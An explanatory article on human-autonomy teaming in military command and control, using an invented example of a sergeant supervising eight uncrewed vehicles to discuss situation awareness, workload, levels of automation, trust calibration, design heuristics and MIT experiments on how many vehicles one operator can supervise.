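# Human-autonomy teaming in command and control: how people and autonomous agents share decisions under uncertainty

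## What a commander of uncrewed vehicles has to know, remember and decide

Human-autonomy teaming in command and control is the joint direction of military forces by people and software agents, and the research field that studies it. Armed forces want one person, or a small crew, to oversee many uncrewed vehicles. Nobody can steer eight or eighty vehicles by hand, so software plans the routes, monitors the fuel and sensors, and recommends actions or takes them. Researchers study how to divide decisions between people and software, especially when neither has complete information. Some of the field's terms come from soldiers and others from specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and the two groups sometimes use the same word differently.

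In an invented example, Sergeant Hale has the night shift at a coastal airfield, with four small aircraft, two ground vehicles that patrol the fence and two patrol boats. All eight are uncrewed vehicles (UxVs), where the x stands for air, ground or sea (older sources write "unmanned"). At 02:10 a sensor on the north fence trips. A minute later the radar picks up a small boat two kilometres off the fuel pier, with no identification signal. The agent on Hale's console recommends a course of action (COA), a candidate plan for which forces do what, where and when. The plan would send Aircraft 3 to the fence and Boat 1 to meet the unidentified boat. Meanwhile, Aircraft 2 has to land for a fresh battery by 02:25, and Hale has promised to call the guard at the main gate when a supply convoy reaches the last bridge.

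### Directing forces through a machine

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines command and control (C2) as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. The commander drives planning, preparation, execution and assessment through a continuous cycle of understanding the situation, visualizing an outcome and a way to reach it, deciding, and directing. A strict reading excludes Hale, because the doctrine treats "control" as an authority that one commander delegates to another and calls the minute-by-minute directing of aircraft "battle management". Human-factors researchers use C2 more loosely, for anyone who works out what is happening, chooses actions, assigns them and follows the result.

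Before going to bed, Hale's captain told her only to keep the runway open and let nothing reach the fuel pier. That is commander's intent, a statement of purpose and desired outcome that guides decisions when the plan no longer fits. Under what the U.S. Air Force calls decentralized execution, subordinates may change their tasks to serve the intent, but only the superior may change the purpose. Hale can therefore pull Boat 1 off its patrol line, but she cannot decide that the runway matters less tonight.

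Aircraft 3 holds its height in a gust on its way to the fence. This is automation as the glossary in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines it, because a device performs a function without continuous input from an operator. The glossary reserves "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. An agent that works out a new route when smoke closes the direct line to the fence is closer to autonomy. The boundary between the two is not sharp. It also shifts over the years under an older definition in the same glossary, which describes automation as a machine doing something a person used to do. For Hale's purposes, an autonomous agent is software that chooses or recommends actions within limits set by people.

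Hale's job is supervisory control rather than flying. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes this as a loop in which a person intermittently receives feedback from a computer and gives it commands, while the computer is connected to the process itself. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles for the supervisor, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. By 02:12 Hale has planned and instructed, and is monitoring Aircraft 3 as it crosses the map. If it strays towards the runway's approach path, she will intervene. The next morning she learns from the log that the agent leaves too little margin there, and she warns the day crew.

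Supervisory control could equally describe someone minding a chemical plant. Human-autonomy teaming (HAT) adds interdependence. The literature review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* defines it as people and agents working towards a common goal and depending on each other, with the agent having its own role and some power to direct itself. Hale's agent fits this definition if it tracks batteries that she has stopped looking at and needs her to judge what the boat is. Even then, it may not be a teammate. Chen and colleagues observed in 2010 that people still treated uncrewed systems as sophisticated equipment.

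### What Hale has to know

Situation awareness (SA) is the usual term for knowing what is going on. The National Academies use human-factors engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels. Perception means noticing the elements of the scene, such as an alarm on the north fence, a boat at two kilometres making twelve knots, or Aircraft 2 at 22 percent battery. Comprehension means understanding their significance, for instance that the boat is heading straight for the pier and that only Boat 1 is close enough to meet it. Projection means predicting what will happen next. At twelve knots, the boat will cover two kilometres in a little under five and a half minutes, so it will reach the pier before 02:17.

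An operator can see every icon on the screen and still miss that two of them are about to meet. She also has to know what the agent is working on, how confident it is and what it will do next. A team has situation awareness, in Endsley's sense, when every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. If the guard at the gate needs to know where the convoy is, it isn't enough for Hale to know.

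*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits on SA. Working memory holds a small amount of information in mind while a person uses it. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives two classic estimates of its capacity. George Miller put it at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group that means something to the person. For example, the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 can become four chunks. The figure drops to about three when people cannot silently repeat the material to themselves, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, and Hale can hardly rehearse anything while she is talking on the radio. Psychologists still disagree about what the limit consists of and how to measure it, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains. Eight vehicles,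 each with a position, a battery level and a task, make 24 items, far more than any of these estimates. Hale has to remember a few groups ("the boats have the pier") and read the rest off the display.

### What Hale has to remember to do

The call to the gate depends on a different kind of memory, prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Its peculiarity is that one must "remember to remember", as Dismukes (2010) puts it in *Remembrance of Things Future*. If someone asked Hale at 02:14 what she promised the guard, she could answer at once, but nobody is going to ask her. The intention drops out of her awareness while other work fills her attention, and then it has to come back at the right moment without a prompt. Most failures happen at that last step.

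Calling when the convoy reaches the bridge is an event-based intention. Landing Aircraft 2 by 02:25 is time-based, and there may be no event on the screen to mark the moment. Hale should also finish checking the ground vehicle's camera, which the alarm interrupted, and keep glancing at the fence while she deals with the boat. Some psychologists would not count these last two tasks as prospective memory, because she never formed an explicit intention to do them. Dismukes sensibly counts them, because people who fail at such tasks think of themselves as having forgotten.

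### What the work costs her

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost to an operator of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the operator as well as the task. The same five minutes could impose a high workload on Hale and a low one on a veteran, even if both achieved the same result at the pier. One person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles before performance falls, but their workload may be high well before then.

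Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, is still the standard instrument for measuring workload. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) sets out the full procedure. The operator sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. Each scale's weight is the number of times she picks it. She then rates each scale from 0 to 100, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings.

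| Scale | Hale's rating | Times chosen (weight) | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1,080, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 72. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the unweighted average of the six ratings, called the "raw" TLX, which is 56 for Hale. Just over half of the 16-point gap comes from physical demand, which she rated low and never chose in the pairs. The rest comes from the heavier weights on the scales she rated high, mainly mental and temporal demand. So two studies that both report "the NASA-TLX" may have measured different things.

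In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock point out that subjective workload ratings often disagree with physiological measures and with performance, and they question whether workload is a single thing. A TLX score is therefore best read as a report of how the work felt. Hart and Staveland had a partial answer to this criticism, which was that the experience matters in its own right because an operator who feels overloaded may start dropping tasks even when the demands are objectively low.

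### Four kinds of uncertainty

At 02:13 Hale is unsure of many things. They fall into four kinds, which are worth separating because each calls for a different next step.

Some of the commander's uncertainty is about the world, such as whether a boat belongs to a fisherman with a broken transponder or to an attacker, or whether a person or a deer tripped the fence sensor. To find out, she has to send a vehicle with a camera, which takes time.

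She may also be uncertain about her own vehicles. Aircraft 3 last reported its position 40 seconds ago, and her map still shows it there. It may since have reached the fence, lost its radio link or come down in the trees. If she looked at the fence again through someone else's camera, she would learn about the intruder but not the aircraft. To find out what happened to the aircraft, she needs the link restored or a second vehicle to find it.

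Hale also has to judge the agent's own model, the assumptions and learned patterns behind its recommendations. Its developers may have trained the boat classifier on daytime images, or its route planner may assume a tide that turned an hour ago. The National Academies call automation brittle when it fails, often unexpectedly, at the limits of what its designers built it for, and use "model drift" for the loss of accuracy that occurs when the relation between a model's inputs and outputs changes over time. Neither problem necessarily shows on the screen. If the agent labels the contact "fishing boat, 92 percent", the figure covers uncertainty about the boat within the model, but not the chance that the model is wrong for a dark night with a swell running. Hale could judge that chance better if the agent were more transparent, meaning that it showed its plan, reasoning, forecast and uncertainty.

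She may also be unsure what the captain wants. The quickest way to defend the pier would be to launch the two aircraft still on the ground, but that would close the runway for ten minutes, and he told her to keep it open. She doesn't know whether he meant even when the pier needs defending. She can't learn that from a camera, or from a better model unless somebody has told the agent how the captain would weigh defending the pier against keeping the runway open. She has to call him or decide as she believes he would.

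### From advice to action

The common scale for how much an agent decides without a human has ten levels of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978, and Chen and colleagues print a later version. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Most of the argument over how much the agent should decide is about the middle levels. At level 4 the agent suggests one action, "send Boat 1", and Hale has to give the order herself. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion once she approves. At level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto, say 20 seconds, before it sends Boat 1.

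Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the commander doesn't respond. If Hale is on the radio to the gate and misses the message, the boat stays where it is at level 5 but goes at level 6. Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. Faster systems drop even the veto. In on-the-loop control, as the National Academies define it, nobody expects the person to catch an error before it happens, though she may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

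A system can use different levels of automation for different tasks. The agent might gather sensor data without human involvement, rank the contacts by threat subject to Hale's veto, and fire only with her consent. The level can also change during the shift. Automation is adaptable if Hale changes the level, and adaptive if the system changes it, for example when her workload rises. According to Cummings and colleagues, too much automation erodes operators' skills and SA and makes them slower to diagnose a failure and take over, while too little overloads them with routine work under time pressure. Several researchers now reject the single scale as a guide to design, but its terms remain in general use.

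### How far to believe the agent

Whatever the level, Hale has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and the National Academies use this definition. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Lee and See note that trust matters most where the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and Hale can't stop to audit a classifier at 02:14. She can err through misuse, which is relying on automation where that isn't warranted, or through disuse, which is rejecting help that would have been good.

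A commander with calibrated trust relies on the agent as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Chen and colleagues give a simple rule for this.

Intervene if P(own decision is correct) > P(automated decision is correct)

Suppose the agent identifies 90 percent of boats correctly on calm nights and Hale identifies 80 percent, but in a heavy swell the agent falls to 60 percent and Hale only to 75. She should leave the agent alone on calm nights and overrule it in a heavy swell when they disagree, although neither she nor the software has changed. A level of trust that is right on average can therefore be wrong on a particular night. Following whichever of them is more likely to be right has two problems as a rule. Hale doesn't know either probability, and the rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas a wasted trip to inspect a fisherman uses some fuel and a missed attacker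 could destroy the pier.

Automation bias is one form of misuse. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, so that people favour its output even when other information contradicts it. At 02:15 the camera on Boat 1 shows the contact with no nets, no lights and nobody on deck, still heading for the pier. The label still reads "fishing boat, 92 percent". If Hale glances at the picture but goes by the label and calls Boat 1 back, that is automation bias, even if the contact turns out to be a fishing boat. If the camera had shown only fog, and she had gone by the label because it is usually right on such nights, she might have lost the pier without any bias.

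## Design principles proposed for human-autonomy teams

A better console might have helped Hale with the boat by warning her that nobody had tested the classifier at night, or by showing the label beside the camera picture and flagging that the two disagreed. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into general principles that developers can apply before a system fails. Most of the principles come from studies of how people work together, so they are a good starting point only if an agent can be something like a colleague.

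### Ten challenges taken from human teams

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives an early list that later ones draw on. It starts with what people need in order to coordinate. They enter a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, even when this sets back their own short-term goals, and to correct misunderstandings. They must also be able to predict each other, redirect each other when priorities change, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Drivers, for example, have a compact to follow the rules of the road. A driver who breaks it to rush somebody to hospital may switch on the hazard lights so that other drivers stop relying on their usual predictions.

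Common ground takes effort even among people. At an Army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event came up on a large shared display. The display didn't show who had seen it, so the brigade commander did an aide's job and called one of his staff to check.

The ten challenges apply these ideas to software. An agent must enter into the compact, which includes warning its teammates when it can no longer do its part. If Hale's planner loses its tide data, it should announce that it can't route the boats. An agent must also model its teammates' intentions and progress, and interpret their signals. If Hale doesn't answer for 20 seconds, she may agree with the plan or be on the radio. The agent must be predictable and make its own status and intentions obvious. Flight management computers often failed to do this, leaving airline pilots confused about what the automation was doing,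 why, and what it would do next.

People must be able to direct the agent. Klein and colleagues favoured doing this through policies, which are limits on the agent's behaviour that people can change while it is running. Hale might set a policy that one boat always stays within a kilometre of the pier. The agent must also be able to negotiate goals, and its planning software must treat every plan as provisional. If the agent ranks as a subordinate, commander's intent limits what it may negotiate. It could argue with Hale about which boat to send, but not about whether the pier needs defending.

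The remaining two challenges are to help manage everyone's attention and to limit the effort that coordination takes. Automation on an airliner can compensate for ice on one wing without the crew noticing. The crew find out when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and by then they may take over too late or unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues point out that such an alarm tends to go off too early and too often, or too late, but they offer no general solution.

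Meeting one challenge can also make another harder to meet. If an agent learns that Hale prefers boats to aircraft and starts to plan accordingly, it has a better model of her, but she can no longer predict tonight's plan from last night's. The ten challenges are well-argued proposals drawn from cases, but the paper reports no experiment showing that an agent that met them would improve a team's results.

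### What supervisors said they needed

The National Academies recommend field observation and interviews as the best way to learn how people will use a system. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles in 2012, nearly all of whom had worked as vehicle operators, sensor operators or mission commanders. The first six helped draw up a chart of the tasks in each role, grouped under monitor, detect, assess and decide. Then 13 experts from a commercial supplier of uncrewed aircraft coloured in the chart twice, once to show current practice and once to show an ideal division of labour about 20 years later. The five colours stood for levels of autonomy from "fully human" to "fully autonomous".

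The interviewees marked the great majority of tasks in 2012 as fully human, including all of the mission commander's. For the future, they gave software much of the work of detecting and assessing problems with vehicles and sensors. They kept people more involved in choosing what to do, in the mission commander's tasks, and in more critical events. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks because the interviewers had told them beforehand that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people rather than replace them.

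The complaints about existing equipment are more convincing, because the experts were describing their own work. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, received an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. The alert appeared in a flight mode that temporarily did not hold altitude, in which case the aircraft would correct itself. It also appeared when the pilot had not pushed the speed lever fully forward, in which case it would not. To find out which had happened, the pilot had to search several other displays, although the system already held the relevant information. Operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could see what had changed. One trainer said it felt as if 90 percent of the training was spent developing and teaching work-arounds.

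Eight Air Force trainers then considered what a future anomaly detector should show. They wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once, and were willing to look up details such as its exact expected duration. Similarly, at 02:13 Hale would need to know that Aircraft 3 has a serious communications fault, but not exactly how long it is expected to last. Cook and Smallman also wanted trend displays, so that a supervisor could step in before a reading crossed an alarm threshold. These would partly solve the problem of the iced wing, provided that Hale has time to look at them.

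### Why critics gave up on levels

The five colours were a simplified version of the levels of automation, and the study shows a limitation of such scales. The chart recorded how much of each task the software should do, but not what information the operator and the software would have to exchange as they worked. Cook and Smallman needed the interviews with the trainers to identify that information.

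In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because the levels don't account for interdependence among the members. For example, two consoles might both work at level 5, where the agent acts once the operator approves. The first shows only "Send Boat 1?" and two buttons. The second also shows that the plan leaves the southern channel empty and lets the operator substitute Boat 2, so she can improve the plan even though the level of autonomy is the same.

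New automation gives the operator another thing to monitor. A scale of levels also obscures this added work, because it encourages designers to think of the software as taking some tasks and the operator as keeping the rest. When the classifier takes over identifying boats, Hale has to judge the classifier, a job she didn't have before and that no level describes. Cook and Smallman warned against defining the human role as whatever the automation leaves over, and tried to avoid treating automation as something that runs at a few rigid levels.

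The method in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence between team members. The designer breaks the work into small tasks, lists the abilities each requires, and asks which team members could do each task, how reliably, and who could help. Help is necessary when no team member can do the task alone. It can also be optional but make the work faster or more reliable, and a designer who asks only who does each task will probably overlook this optional help.

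Only Boat 1 can get a camera close enough to identify the boat off the pier. The classifier can identify the boat from the picture by itself, but Hale does this better in a heavy swell, so her help, which is optional on most nights, is valuable on this one. The console must therefore show her the picture and a warning that the classifier is working outside its usual conditions (observability). It must also show her when Boat 1 will come within camera range, so that she can finish her radio call first (predictability). If she changes the label to "unknown", the planner has to use her correction (directability). *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already named observability and directability as the two fundamental characteristics of a good automated team member. Coactive design adds predictability and, more usefully, a way to work out what each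 of the three requires for a particular task.

Designers who use this method have to repeat the analysis for every task, and they can provide only for the dependencies they foresee. Levels describe a whole team poorly, but they are reasonable settings for single functions. They are still useful for deciding in advance whether the agent may act when the operator doesn't respond, because interdependence doesn't settle that question of authority.

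### Nine heuristics for judging a system

Principles this general don't tell a programmer what to build. Researchers led by Patricia McDermott at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tried to provide more specific guidance. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) describe how they reviewed 76 papers, summarised the 39 most useful and sorted the advice into ten themes. One theme, design process, covers how developers should work. The other nine describe the system itself and can serve as heuristics, or rules of thumb, for judging it. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) lists the same nine among the measures used in a military trial in Australia.

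The features in the table come from the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). Most of the violations are invented examples for Hale's console.

| Heuristic | What it means | A feature that supports it | A way to violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The operator can see what the agent is doing and why | A progress bar that names the current step, such as "retrieving routes" | A new task appears on the list with no reason given |
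| Predictability | She can tell what it will do next | An "armed" light, which means that the autopilot will descend when it meets the approach path | The agent recalls a boat at a fuel limit that the console never displays |
| Directability | She can redirect it quickly | Buttons to pause or cancel a running task | Moving a vehicle from one task to another is slow and awkward |
| Directing attention | It alerts her to what matters, in time to act | Chevrons that close in on a pilot's display as an automatic pull-up approaches | A low battery and an approaching boat set off the same beep |
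| Adaptability | It can cope with the unexpected | New routes when someone closes a block of airspace | A vehicle with a dead sensor carries on searching |
| Calibrated trust | She knows when to rely on it | A notice that a targeting system does well over land and worse over water | The console shows one accuracy figure for all weathers |
| Common ground | Each side knows the other's aims and assumptions | A window where planner and agent each list their top three threats | Hale learns by phone that the convoy has turned back, and has no way to enter it |
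| Information presentation | She can understand the data without extra work | A graph of humidity over time | She has to subtract battery readings in her head |
| Exploring the solution space | Both sides can propose and compare different plans | A prompt asking whether she has considered moving a certain ground vehicle | All three "alternatives" send Boat 1 by slightly different routes |

Some of the nine principles overlap. Predictability is observability applied to the future. Common ground differs from observability because it requires information to flow in both directions. A console that explains everything to Hale but can't take in what she knows would provide observability but not common ground. Observability also covers much of what other researchers include in models of agent transparency.

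Three of the violations, those for observability, directability and adaptability, come from a real system. In July 2017, evaluators tried the heuristics on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles. It had the progress bar, and it rerouted vehicles around closed airspace. But some tasks that the software had started by itself appeared on the list without explanation, and the operator had to investigate why. The agent also didn't explain why it couldn't meet the user's preferences. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until the operator noticed, even though the 2012 experts had identified fault detection as a job for software.

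McDermott and colleagues had written the method as a questionnaire, but in the trial the answers became shorter and less useful as people worked through it, so they recommend an interview instead. Users rate each heuristic high, medium or low. These ratings found faults in the trial, but they are opinions about a design and can't show that a team made better decisions with it.

Calibrated trust is harder to support than the table suggests. In the guide's example, a targeting system tells its user that it is 99 percent accurate in identifying targets over land but misses 22 percent of targets over water. The two figures measure different things. An operator using the system over water also needs to know how often it reports a target that isn't there, because a system may avoid misses by raising constant false alarms.

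A developer can't implement the whole list, either. The guide warns that its detailed requirements may contradict each other, since no single system needs all of them. The 2017 paper recommends concentrating on three to five themes and rewriting general requirements for the job at hand. One general requirement is that people can enter information the algorithm didn't originally consider. In a fuel-planning tool, this becomes a box where a logistician enters how fast troops will move, given their casualties and the weight of their supplies. None of the nine themes is about training, which Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Horizons*, include among four "tenets of trust" for the U.S. Air Force.

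McDermott and colleagues drew on both the ten challenges and Christoffersen and Woods, so the agreement between these lists, including on directability, isn't independent support. A test on a new system would be stronger evidence. In *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021) applied design questions from experts in transport planning to an existing control station for uncrewed vehicles. They found the questions relevant, and thought that some would probably have led designers to the pictorial icons the station used. But because the station was already built, the exercise can't show that a team starting from the questions would have built a good one.

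Calhoun and colleagues call guidance on controls and displays for joint decisions "scarce", whereas the MITRE guide describes a wealth of published guidance that developers rarely use. They can both be right, because there are plenty of principles but much less advice on details such as which icon to draw or when to interrupt. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) looked back on forty years of design guidance from this and related fields, found that it had lacked large-scale impact, and began writing new heuristics.

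### Teammates or tools

All these lists treat teamwork as a good model for what a machine should do. The main doubt about that appears in the ten challenges themselves, where Klein and colleagues cite Charles Billings and David Woods, who argued that people and machines differ inherently in their ability to coordinate and that this will always cause difficulties for designers. Woods was also one of the five people who wrote the ten challenges, so the model's supporters and doubters are not entirely separate groups.

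The strongest argument for treating autonomous systems as tools rather than teammates concerns responsibility. A guard who promises to watch the fence knows that leaving it can lead to discipline, but nobody can discipline a route planner. If its makers call it a teammate, Hale may expect it to warn her of dangers they did not build it to detect, and she may check it less. Yet she remains responsible for what happens at the pier. The MITRE guide says that people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs, so they must be able to stop or override it. Someone who favours tools would go further and give her software with a narrow, fixed function that she can learn thoroughly, leaving coordination to people.

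In 2004 Klein and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that no automation existing or expected at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and that future agents might be teammates only in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models have since weakened the point about language, because an agent can now ask what a loosely worded order means. They haven't weakened the point about responsibility and may have strengthened it, since Hale is more likely to mistake a fluent agent for a colleague.

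A person can safely treat a machine as a tool only if she can check it. Pilots are comfortable relying on an autopilot because it does a fixed job and the instruments show whether it is working. Many of them would feel differently about going into combat beside an autonomous wingman. Hale's planner is more like the wingman. It weighs batteries, tides and threats across eight vehicles, and she can't redo its calculations before the boat arrives. She needs to know its goal, what it has left out and whether it is near its limits, which are things colleagues routinely tell each other. The automation on the iced wing was a good tool by the usual standard because it did its job without interrupting the crew, but as a result they took over too late.

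Morey and colleagues agree with this reply because, they argue, machines increasingly behave like active cognitive agents rather than passive tools. But they also found that past guidance had limited impact, which is evidence against any claim that designing for teamwork has already been shown to work in the field.

Both sides would build much of the same console, one that lets Hale see what the planner is doing and stop it. They disagree about whether the planner should also interpret her silence, question her goals and interrupt her on its own initiative. An experiment could test these abilities one at a time by giving every operator the same planner and switching on one ability for half of them. Observability and directability should come first, because they are justified whichever side is right. Developers who want the planner to guess what Hale is thinking should have to show that doing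 so helps her.

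## How many vehicles one person can supervise: the MIT planner experiments

A developer could follow all of these principles and still not know whether eight vehicles are too many for Hale. Researchers have tried to calculate how many vehicles one person can supervise, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Mary Cummings tested such calculations on people at simulated consoles. The group reported its two main experiments in 2005 and 2011. The software is dated, but researchers are still revising the formula behind the experiments.

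### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and other robotics researchers developed the measure for ground robots. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long an unattended vehicle performs acceptably, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard.

Suppose Hale had only identical patrol aircraft. Each could fly for 180 seconds before it needed a new instruction, and she took 20 seconds to work out and give one. After instructing one aircraft, she could instruct nine others before the first needed her again, so she could supervise ten in all.

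FO = NT / IT + 1 = 180 / 20 + 1 = 10

With ten aircraft, Hale would spend all of every 200 seconds giving instructions, and this would work only if each aircraft needed her just as she finished with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By these figures, Hale would reach 70 percent with seven aircraft.

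### When vehicles have to wait

In practice, a vehicle may need Hale while she is busy with another, or without her noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula. It consists of queueing time (WTQ) in the first case and time due to lost situation awareness (WTSA) in the second.

WT = sum of all WTQ + sum of all WTSA

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle also waits while the operator thinks about its problem and enters a command, but the formula already includes that wait in interaction time.

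If each of Hale's aircraft waits an extra 40 seconds, perhaps 10 in a queue and 30 unnoticed, her fan-out falls from ten to 180 / 60 + 1 = 4. Engineers would have to triple the neglect time to 540 seconds to get back to ten. An alarm that eliminated the unnoticed waits would raise her fan-out to seven without any change to the aircraft.

The formula is crude because it counts the time a vehicle waits in a queue as time the operator spends working on that vehicle, when she is actually working on another one. Queues also lengthen as she takes on more vehicles, so waits measured with four aircraft would probably be too short for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

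### Four aircraft and four kinds of decision support

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes in full the experiment that produced the waiting times. Twelve people, nine of them officer trainees or serving officers, each supervised four simulated strike aircraft that flew themselves. They had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets, each within a set time window. The aircraft started with a workable plan, but unexpected events then disrupted it, such as a new target appearing or a fault forcing an aircraft to go home. Each person did one session with seven such events and another with thirteen.

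Three people used each of four versions of the console. The levels in the table are those of the ten-level scale of automation.

| Version | Level | What the software did | Result in the session with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the targets and times in a table | Middling score |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline, up to 15 minutes ahead | Middling score |
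| Active | 4 | Highlighted busy periods on the timeline and recommended targets to delay | Lowest score, most waiting |
| Super active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds | Highest score, least waiting |

More support did not steadily improve performance. In the busier session, the super active group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the group with a plain table. In the calmer session, the four groups did not differ significantly. With only three people in each group, one unusually good operator could have changed how the groups ranked.

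The active version's failure is the most useful result, because its recommendations looked like the help an overloaded person needs. When the software predicted that several aircraft would need attention at once, it suggested asking a simulated headquarters to postpone one of the targets. Headquarters was more likely to agree to earlier requests. The chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t was the seconds left before the deadline, so a request made 15 minutes ahead succeeded 86 percent of the time and one made a minute ahead only 12 percent. Operators knew that early requests did better but didn't know the odds, and they often kept asking until the last moment. Each request took five seconds, during which they couldn't make another. A successful request could also create a new clash later in the schedule.

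Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the highlighting led people to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. People using the passive and active timelines also neglected the map and often let aircraft fly through areas marked as dangerous. The people with only a table had to keep comparing it with the clock on the map screen, so they looked at both.

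The super active version had a different weakness. Its operators were quick to change routes, which they saw as their own job, but they sometimes let the software fire when they should have used the veto. Across all four groups, operators destroyed eight targets that headquarters had already taken off the list, seven of them in the busier session. The manual and super active groups made more of these errors than the other two, although the numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. If Hale's console worked like the super active version, she might move the boats well and still let one of them fire on a fisherman.

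### What the aircraft were waiting for

In an average session, the aircraft waited 264 seconds because the operator had lost situation awareness, 82 seconds while the operator dealt with their problems and 35 seconds in queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of waiting in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the busier session's waits into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent for the super active version and by as much as 67 percent for the others.

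These figures probably overstate how much the operators failed to notice. Mitchell and colleagues counted a wait as interaction if the operator was attending to the aircraft, and as queueing if she was busy with another and then moved promptly to the waiting one. They attributed all other waits to lost awareness, so an operator who saw that an aircraft needed her and decided to leave it would have counted as unaware. The waits attributed to lost awareness also correlated very strongly with low scores (r = −0.89), but partly because each missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

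Recordings of individual sessions show more directly what happened when operators had too much to do. One operator became confused about an aircraft's route and left it circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, while he flew two of the others almost perfectly. Another tried to keep all four aircraft going and did badly with all of them, but his performance improved greatly once he gave up on finding targets for one. Operators may therefore do better to abandon one vehicle deliberately than to divide their attention equally, and a console could help by showing which vehicle they can most safely leave.

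Mitchell and colleagues infer that there will always be a clear limit to the number of vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person has to keep up with events. An experiment with four aircraft can't support such a general claim. The limit depends on whether the supervisor has to keep up with each vehicle separately, and nobody tries to do that with a swarm of a hundred or more.

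### A planner in every vehicle

MIT's next system, a planner called OPS-USERS, relieved the operator of managing individual vehicles. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which one person at a desktop computer supervised four simulated uncrewed vehicles: a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The mission was to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

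The planner is decentralised. Every vehicle carries its own copy, and the vehicles divide the work by auction. When a new task comes up, each vehicle calculates how much the task would improve the score of its own plan and bids that amount. If inspecting a boat would add eight points to Boat 1's plan and five to Aircraft 4's, Boat 1 wins. The vehicles repeat the process until no two hold the same task. For four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. If the radio link to the operator fails, the vehicles can carry on with their tasks and still swap them among themselves.

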